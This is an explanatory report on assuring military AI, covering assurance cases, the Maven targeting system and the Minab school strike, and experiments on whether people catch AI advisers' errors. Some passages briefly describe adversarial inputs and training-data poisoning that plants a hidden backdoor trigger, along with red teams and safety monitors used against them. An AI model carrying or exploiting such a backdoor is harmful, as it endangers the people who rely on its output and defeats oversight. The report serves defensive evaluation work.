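# Assurance of military AI: intelligence analysis, logistics, and autonomous aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles

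## What assurance means and how a system's risk is described

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that people or simpler programs used to do. Engineers train much of it on examples instead of writing out its rules. Its three main uses are decision support, logistics and autonomous platforms. Decision-support software provides information or recommendations, while a person formally decides. For example, a program might go through hours of drone video and mark the frames that seem to show a vehicle, so that an analyst only has to look at those. In logistics, a program might use vibration records to estimate when mechanics should replace a helicopter gearbox. Autonomous platforms are aircraft, vessels and ground vehicles that can choose their own movements for some time without a human command for each one. An uncrewed boat, for example, might change course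 to avoid a fishing vessel.

Armed forces routinely promise to test AI systems before relying on them. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, in which AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools, will scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department committed itself to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. It concludes that they justify less than the promise implies, and that the problem lies mainly in the reasoning from a test result to a statement about the system in the field.

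### Claims, evidence and argument

That reasoning should produce assurance, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, used within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. The paper comes from the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit research company MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. In its vocabulary, an assurance claim is a statement that the people concerned must be sufficiently confident in before the system counts as assured. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim is true.

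The top-level claim in every assurance case is the definition of assurance applied to the system, which is that within its scope, the system will achieve its purpose and pose no unacceptable risk throughout its life. The system must do both, so a boat that avoids collisions by stopping at every wave does not meet the claim, because it fails to achieve its purpose.

Three more terms come, with slight changes, from the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can lead to harm. A mishap is the event, or chain of events, that results in harm. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. For an uncrewed boat, a radar that loses small contacts in heavy rain is a hazard and a collision is a mishap; the risk depends on how bad a collision would be and how likely one is. Kapusta and colleagues replaced the standard's list of harms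 with a broader notion that includes damage to society and the mission as well as to people, property and the environment. The terms therefore also apply to a faulty parts forecast that grounds half a squadron without hurting anyone.

A harmless example shows how the parts fit together. Imagine a program that forecasts how many lunches an army training base will need, so that the kitchen can order food the day before. The claim is that on ordinary weekdays the kitchen will run short no more than twice a year. Two sub-claims support it:

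- The forecast is seldom far too low. As evidence, the developers kept the records of 250 weekdays, about a year, out of the training data and ran the program on them. On ten of those days it fell short by more than the kitchen's reserve of twenty meals.
- The head cook catches most bad forecasts before ordering. As evidence, testers slipped ten forecasts that were far too low into a month's work, and the cook corrected nine.

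If there are ten bad days a year and the cook misses one in ten, the kitchen will run short once a year, which is well within the claim. But this assumes that the cook's misses are independent of the program's errors. The program relies mainly on the sign-up sheet on the mess-hall door, and the cook checks the forecast against the same sheet. In the trial, the testers changed the forecast but not the sheet, so the two disagreed. If a visiting company forgets to sign up, the forecast and the sheet will agree but both will be wrong, and the cook will have no reason to object. If forgotten sign-ups cause all ten bad days, the kitchen will run short ten times a year.

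Both pieces of evidence are sound, but there is a gap in the step that joins them. A reviewer can find it because someone wrote the step down. Some forms of assurance case also list each assumption as a separate entry. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) does this for a digital replica of British airspace. The assumption that the sheet is correct should have been listed in the same way.

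Kapusta and colleagues divide this work into three phases. To prepare for assurance, developers describe the need, the system, its users and its scope, including foreseeable misuse. They then set the claims and decide what evidence each will require and who will review it. To establish assurance, they repeatedly test the system, analyse the results, make repairs and check that the repairs worked. Assessments can include audits, surveys, inspections and simulations as well as tests. This phase ends only when the designated people accept the case for the top-level claim. To maintain assurance, the operating organisation monitors the system, controls its versions, investigates incidents and reassesses it at regular intervals, after major changes and when an unforeseen risk appears.

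One argument for a single assurance case is that specialists otherwise check only their own areas. Kapusta and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot whose security testers look for familiar software flaws while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether a doctored image could make the robot swerve. The Pentagon has traditionally divided the work this way.

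### Why conventional testing falls short

Testers cannot try every condition a system might meet. With conventional systems, engineers can usually infer what happens between the points they tested. An aircraft's behaviour changes smoothly within its performance envelope, a range of altitudes, speeds and weather, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. Learned systems often lack this smoothness. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a small change in input can produce a large change in output, performance can be poor at scattered points in the middle of the range, and in most cases no theory predicts where. Standard statistical test plans interpolate between test points, so they tend to overestimate how predictable such a system is. The department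 therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to search for the worst case by using each result to choose the next test. It exempts AI that follows rules written by people from this advice, because it regards such AI as ordinary software.

Learned systems also lack a full specification. Nobody can write down everything that makes a shape in an aerial photograph a lorry, so engineers train the system on examples instead. Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, observes in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that the training data then contains a large part of the requirements, but only in imprecise form. Engineers can trace a requirement in conventional software to the code that fulfils it, but they often cannot do this with a trained network, and when a test fails it may be unclear what to change.

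So the data needs checking as closely as the program. The examples should cover every situation the mission will bring, in roughly the proportions in which they will occur, and the labels should be correct. The training target can also be wrong. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical case of a chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for catching every attack. The penalty for missed attacks in training is so heavy that the detector would score very well on detection but raise many more false alarms, possibly so many that troops could no longer use it.

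Even good evidence becomes outdated as a system or its inputs change. Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives, so that they differ from the data on which engineers trained and tested it. A new season, a new camouflage pattern or a worn sensor can cause it. Retraining, by contrast, changes the model itself. Version control records retraining, but Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps a memory of earlier work can behave differently from one week to the next even though nobody has changed its software, so nothing prompts a new test. They drew on a review of 240 documented testing practices, but their conclusion about agents is mostly an inference from how the methods work, because experiments on agents in military command are still lacking.

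An enemy also chooses some of the inputs to a military system. Adversarial inputs are altered to make a model fail, sometimes by changes too small for a person to notice. An attacker who can reach the training data may need to change only a small part of it to plant a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. Tests under ordinary conditions give little protection against an opponent who is searching for the unusual conditions that make the system fail. Both Dstl and Kapusta and colleagues recommend red teams, groups that try to break the system before an enemy does.

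### Five questions about a system

These difficulties affect a drone boat differently from a system that forecasts lunch demand. A risk profile records the differences by describing how an error leads to harm, how much time there is to stop it, who or what can catch it, how many decisions the same fault affects, and how well tests can reproduce real conditions.

An AI system's error can cause harm directly or through the people who act on its output. On an autonomous boat, a wrong steering decision can directly cause a collision. A wrong label on a drone image causes harm only if an analyst repeats it and a commander acts on it, and the people harmed may have no contact with the software. In logistics, a wrong forecast can leave a worn part in an aircraft or use up spares by replacing sound parts.

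A system's risk depends partly on how much time people have to stop it. An operator may have only seconds to stop a boat closing on a pier, while a planner may have weeks to correct a parts forecast. Workload matters as much as how quickly events move. In one command scenario from Richard and colleagues, software continuously reassigns military units and officers approve each change. The more changes the software proposes, the less time officers have to check each one, so they have the least time when operations are most intense.

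**Who or what can catch an error?** The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes three levels of human involvement that American usage distinguishes for weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that no US rule requires a human in the loop, though officials often cite one. Kapusta and colleagues use the same labels for AI systems generally. The labels describe a person's place in the process, but not whether that person has the information, authority and time to notice an error. They also don't account for automation bias, the tendency to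 accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt.

In run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor takes control when a complex controller is about to break a safety limit. This shifts part of the burden of proof from the controller to the monitor and its fallback. The Department of Defense expects testers to show that the monitor detects problems in time, that control switches promptly, and that the fallback can do its job.

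Dstl separates the risk of a single use from exposure, which grows with the number of systems and the time they run. Suppose a steering fault causes one collision in every 10,000 hours at sea. A 100-hour trial of one boat has about a one per cent chance of revealing it, but 200 boats that each run for 1,000 hours would have about 20 collisions. The collisions may also come in clusters, because identical software tends to fail in identical conditions, whereas 200 human helmsmen would not all make the same mistake in the same fog. An analysis tool can likewise repeat an error across thousands of images in an afternoon.

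**How well can tests reproduce real conditions?** A system's operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the places, weather, traffic, tasks and users for which it was designed and tested. The words "within its defined scope" in the top-level claim refer to these conditions. Dstl gives the example of a vehicle designed for American interstates, which should not be expected to cope with British country roads. Makers of self-driving cars can list road types, speeds and weather in advance. Richard and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for military command, because an opponent will try to create situations that are not on the list. Simulation can widen the range of tests, but only with separate evidence that it resembles real conditions.

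### Depth and type

The answers inform two separate decisions, how deep the assurance should be and what type it should be. Depth is how much evidence to demand, how independent its reviewers must be, and how senior the person who accepts the remaining risk must be. For the most critical algorithms, Dstl wants an independent team to test with independent data, and it expects the cost to rise with the level of assurance. Type is the kind of evidence: data audits, simulation, live trials, trials with human users, or monitoring in service. A learned flight controller and a tool that proposes targets may both need the deepest review, but they need different evidence. The controller needs simulation, flight trials and proof that its monitor works. The targeting tool needs an audit of its data. It also needs trials in which analysts under time pressure are given some wrong answers by the tool,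 because testing it on more images would not show whether a tired analyst questions a label.

Kapusta and colleagues do not say how much assurance is enough. Their process requires developers to set criteria by which the people concerned can express confidence, but it prescribes no acceptable level of risk or performance and no method of risk assessment. The omission is reasonable, because no single figure would suit both a system that forecasts demand for lunches and an armed boat. However, two programme offices could complete every step and accept very different collision rates, so following the process is weak evidence that a system is safe enough. In 2021 Dstl called the question of how much is enough unanswered and saw no alternative to arguing case by case. Official schemes in Britain and the United States now set the depth of review for some kinds of system. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section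 1533*, part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress has also ordered the Secretary of Defense to assess all major AI systems with one standard framework.

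## Targeting intelligence: the Maven system and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding and choosing targets. It counts as decision support because a person formally decides on each strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American intelligence database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. People disagree about how much Maven contributed, which matters for assurance because showing that a database is accurate takes different evidence from showing that reviewers have enough time to check each target.

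### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for possible militant hideouts. Google built the early software but withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over and has since extended Maven to most of the steps that lead to a strike. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the current system in March. Together with Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), that account gives roughly this sequence:

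1. Maven merges data from satellites, drones, radar and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures for objects of military interest.
3. The software compares this material with military databases and with open sources such as social media, and proposes targets.
4. It sorts the targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranks them by importance.
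5. It suggests which unit should attack each target, with which weapon and from which direction.
6. After a strike it goes through the damage reports and draws up new target lists, all within minutes.

A language model, at that time Anthropic's Claude, helps users search and summarise documents. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that it does not create targets directly.

People take part at several points. Defense One describes a process in which a commander first asks for options. Intelligence staff then build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists of buildings such as schools. A weaponeer pairs targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, from which operations staff write orders for the units. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026)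 describes one more check for fixed sites that planners chose in advance, in which reviewers confirm 24 to 48 hours before the strike that each target is still legitimate. Pentagon officials say that commanders make the final decision. The military uses Maven this way although, as Horowitz noted, no general American rule requires a human in the loop for weapons.

Target vetting, the check in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation in which a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting.

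Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures describe software from well before the war, so they are weak evidence about the version that Central Command used over Iran. They also cover only the second step in the list, and the problem at Minab began outside that step.

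### The school and its record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. War had broken out that morning, and the school was sending its pupils home. Many parents had half an hour or less to fetch them, according to Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties. An injured teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The second also hit a prayer room where staff had taken some of the children for safety.

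Counts of the dead run from 156 to 182. The Minab county prosecutor gave the lowest in April, revising an earlier official figure of 168. The prosecutor's list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. Airwars has the names of 157 dead, 123 of them children. A United Nations mission also reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The counts of 156 and 157 deserve the most weight because the prosecutor and Airwars both worked from lists of named people.

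Within two weeks a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reports the inquiry's main finding, that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon has not published the full inquiry. Public knowledge of it comes from officials who spoke to journalists, above all for a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relays Bloomberg's account of a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed targeting timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

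Satellite images clearly showed the building's change of use. In 2013 the school building and the base shared one compound, but by 2016 a wall stood between them. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and finds an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017. Sports markings were also visible. Someone without satellite images could still have found the school in Iranian business listings, as Reuters did.

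According to the Los Angeles Times investigation, at least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

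Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". He asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what review follows when they do.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's finding that senior commanders approved the strikes after bypassing alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. Those alerts were a last chance to stop the strike. Cohen quotes two of CNN's sources, who attributed the decision to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If those sources are right, the software worked as intended at this point,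 and the commanders chose to go ahead despite the alerts.

In assurance terms, the stale record was the hazard and the strike was the mishap. The site had changed but its record had stayed the same for years, so the problem was not data drift. A monitor for unusual inputs would not have flagged the record.

### The missing civilian-harm specialists

The Pentagon had been building a further safeguard. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm included red teams to challenge the identification of targets, and ProPublica describes a plan to place prevention specialists inside targeting teams. A study of more than 2,000 incidents supports the case for both. It attributed half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification, according to *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026).

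The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives. That month, senior officials proposed abolishing or shrinking much of the programme. Hegseth announced no decision, but the work stopped anyway. The Army stopped funding red-team instructors and a civilian-harm data platform that was due in October 2025, and many specialists left or moved to other jobs. Current and former personnel told ProPublica that cuts had gutted the mission before the Minab strike. The Intercept (2026) reported in August that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though it may have been a different size in February 2026.

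The evidence that the cuts let the error through is circumstantial. The department had not finished the programme when the cuts began, and the data platform was meant for reports of civilian harm, so it would not by itself have corrected the classification of a building in Minab. The loss of the red teams more plausibly contributed, because their job was to ask before a strike whether a supposed military building might be something else. But a red team would still have had to pick this building out of a very long list, and commanders would have had to listen.

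### Old records or too much speed

According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. Klare cites a White House tally of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces over the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These rates cover the whole campaign, and many people worked in parallel, so they don't show how long one officer spent on each target. They do help estimate how many staff a proper check would need. If an analyst took two hours to compare a site's record with recent images and public sources, checking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, or a day's work for about 170 analysts on twelve-hour shifts.

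Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed human error. They said the naval compound was a fixed site and would have been on a list Central Command had compiled over decades, long before the present version of Maven. Analysts missed the changes or failed to record them, and later reviewers relied on their information. If the sources are right, more AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite images, or search the internet, far faster than people can. The officials who spoke to the New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

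Crootof also rejects blaming the technology, but for a different reason. American forces made comparable mistakes in Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in a strike in 2021. Crootof blames a poor process for choosing targets and the Pentagon's decision to drop the practices that were improving it. Crootof still sees a risk in AI, because it can spread the effects of bad data faster and over more targets, and putting a human in the loop does not fix that.

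Defense One reads the strike as a sign that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them. The strike alone is weak evidence for this, because people can fail to check a record for reasons other than haste. CNN's report that commanders bypassed warnings is more direct evidence. The AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn made a broader point at a congressional hearing in September, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" when people formally approve a machine's recommendations without the time or information to challenge them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

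One disputed fact is whether Maven proposed this particular building. Bloomberg reported that it did, according to EconoTimes, while the retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had probably made the final decision. These accounts could both be consistent with Albergotti's sources, because Maven draws on military databases when it proposes targets and could have recommended a site that analysts had listed years before. The recommendation would then have made an old entry look newly approved without adding any new information.

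The sequence of events suggests that those who blame speed and those who blame the record are explaining different failures. The record stayed wrong between 2019 and 2026, when nobody was in a hurry, so speed cannot be the only cause. Nor can the record, because commanders went ahead despite alerts about old intelligence in the days before the strike. A slower campaign with the same database might still have hit the school in its second week, but the same rate of strikes would probably not have hit it if the database had been sound.

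Under the first view, assurance requires evidence that target records are current and that corrections reach them. Most of this work lies outside Maven, in databases that the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. An assurance case for Maven that takes those databases as correct should state that large assumption. Under the second view, assurance requires trials with human users, run at the pace of a real campaign, to find out how many targets a review team can check before it starts passing bad ones. The second view might also justify a cap on the number of approvals per shift. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because reviewers with unlimited time will still approve a school if every source they consult lists it as a barracks, and a good database will not help much if nobody has time to read the entries marked as doubtful.

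### Tests that might have found the fault

An image-recognition score would not have exposed the problem. Testers calculate this score by showing a model thousands of labelled pictures and counting how often it gives the right label. A model with a perfect score would have correctly found a building at those coordinates, but information about whether it belonged to the Revolutionary Guard came from the database record. The test could even have hidden the error if the testers had taken their labels from the same database, because "military" would then have counted as the right answer for the school.

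An audit of record age would have come much closer. The auditor checks when someone last compared each entry on the target list with fresh evidence, and reports every entry past a set limit. A computer can check the entire list, so sampling is unnecessary. The audit should go by the age of the evidence rather than the date of the last review. Reviewers had repeatedly revalidated the school's entry, so its last review date might have looked reassuring. The images behind the entry were seven years old, according to the New York Times reporting that The Decoder cites.

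A second audit would check the links between databases. Auditors could collect notes disputing a target's classification from every tool in which analysts write them, then trace how many led to a change in the official database and how long that took. If a tool had no connection to that database and no one was assigned to copy its notes across, almost none would have led to a change. An auditor who began with notes about Iran could have found the one from 2019. Even if the auditors had missed it, the audit would have shown that a whole class of corrections was not reaching the official database.

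Both audits look for faults in records, but testers would have to plant faults to learn whether reviewers catch them. In an exercise, they could take a list of real targets, add entries for sites that have changed use, such as a barracks that is now a clinic, and have the usual staff process the list at wartime speed. A trial with 20 planted errors would prove little, because even if reviewers caught them all, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Testers could rule out a miss rate above one per cent only if reviewers caught about 300 planted errors without a miss. The planted errors should also appear in every source that reviewers normally consult. Otherwise the trial will repeat the mistake made with the head cook, whom testers never gave a faulty sign-up sheet.

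It is unclear whether these measures would have saved the school. CNN's sources said the platform had already warned commanders about old intelligence, which is much of what an audit of record age would have told them. Commanders can easily dismiss a warning that appears on a large share of the target list, especially if it does not distinguish a missile battery that nobody has photographed lately from a building with a playground. One remedy is to check every out-of-date entry against maps and public listings of schools and hospitals, and send the matches to an analyst first. Another is to make the warning binding, so that a target with old evidence cannot go forward until a named senior officer accepts the risk in writing. This adds depth of assurance and requires few resources, and an audit could then count the overrides as well as the old records.

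The division of responsibility makes such tests less likely. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency ran Maven until this year, when a Pentagon order moved it to the department's AI office. Central Command approves the strikes. Each organization could test its own part and find it acceptable without checking the 2019 note, which was stored elsewhere. Kapusta and colleagues had this gap in mind when they argued for a single assurance case covering the system as people use it in practice.

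### Central Command's changes

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which follows Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven since the Minab strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source information to show civilian activity near a target, and strengthened the rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

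The open-source information is probably the most valuable of these, since it gives reviewers evidence from outside the military's own database. The flags are harder to judge because their value depends on how many changed sites they miss and how many unchanged ones they mark. Testers need to measure both on sites other than Minab, which the designers now know well. At 1,000 targets a day, a false-alarm rate of five per cent would give analysts 50 extra cases to examine. A rate of 30 per cent would give them 300, and they would soon learn to dismiss the flags without checking. Busy reviewers may also treat the absence of a flag as clearance, which is a form of automation bias.

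Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it detects a school at a site still listed as military, the entry stays wrong until a person changes it, and other users may continue to rely on it. The changes therefore add a check on the data that comes out of the database, but leave people and the delayed MARS project to correct the database itself. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians has also turned to AI. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), it shed most of its employees and abandoned a database of records while building an AI assistant meant to speed up the work.

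Assurance also requires learning from an accident while the system remains in use, and here the record is poor. Analysts usually assess the damage from a notable strike in three stages. For this strike, they completed the first two within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews from the separate investigation, although commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used them. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the process.

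The investigating officer, a general from outside Central Command, submitted the findings in April. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections, although the report had been nearly finished for months. Without the report, outside reviewers cannot compare the changes to Maven with the causes the investigators found.

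## Experiments on whether people catch an AI adviser's errors

The main safety argument for decision-support software is that a person checks its output before anyone acts on it. The argument holds only if that person notices most of the errors, and researchers have begun to test whether people do.

People can trust a machine's advice too much, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Both have probably contributed to deaths. In 2003 the Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the accidents partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026),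 in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Testing the software alone does not show how well people will perform with it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when physicians used it.

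### Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, using a short guide to its shape. They practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to answer, and parts of the aircraft were hidden.

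Participants first gave their own answer. In most cases, a supposed team member then recommended an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The survey randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

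Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Their reliance on the AI rose and then fell with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, on the theory that people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Describing the AI as well tested raised the switching rate by about 1.7 percentage points. Participants who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

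A switch could be correct, because the advice was often right. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. The curve therefore shows how readily people defer to an AI, but it is a poor measure of how many of its errors they catch. Horowitz and Kahn report a more useful result for participants who had done poorly in practice. Among their switches that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, the share that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased.

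### Trials with cadets, soldiers and doctors

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

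The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, while the public switched about as often either way. Commanders would want officers to respond to testing as the cadets did, provided the description is true. An inflated test report would mislead these cadets more than it would mislead people who ignore test reports.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools had become far more familiar.

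The study's figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, counting any failure to switch answers as a rejection. They say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which left 516 trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would have had only about 524 trials with advice in total. The 516 therefore seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

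Two other military experiments found no automation bias. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a person approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software adds, and some labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect. In one set of clips, the cadets made many more mistakes when the person held a camera instead of a rifle, so there was room for correct labels to help. With only 81 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

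*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because a reviewer who is generally wary of a system can still approve a strike on the wrong building.

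Medical experiments have measured errors more directly, and their results are worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also reduced accuracy to below what people achieved unaided.

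The difference probably depends on how easily people could check the advice. The Australian cadets could see the rifle or the camera for themselves, and Dobos and colleagues had warned them that labels might be wrong. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Much targeting work is closer to the radiologists' task, because an analyst looking at a roof often cannot see who uses the building, as at Minab.

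Results from lay participants only partly carry over to trained staff. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, so lay figures may be too pessimistic for simple visual tasks. More experienced radiologists were also misled less often, and experience had the same effect in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with only about 20 trainee doctors. But the most experienced radiologists still got more than half the misleading cases wrong. An assurance case should therefore use a trial with the staff who will use the tool, doing their own task, rather than a catch rate from the public or from cadets who spent 12 minutes on a survey.

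Surveys can show what shapes staff's attitudes to AI, as in Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), a survey of officers at American war colleges, but they can't replace experiments that test whether staff catch its errors. In a study by the National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals said they relied more on advice that came with fuller explanations, but their decisions showed no such increase.

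### How workload changes the number of missed errors

Suppose a tool mislabels 5 per cent of images. A team that reviews 50 labelled images a day will encounter 2.5 errors a day on average. If the team catches 80 per cent of them, it will miss an average of one every two days.

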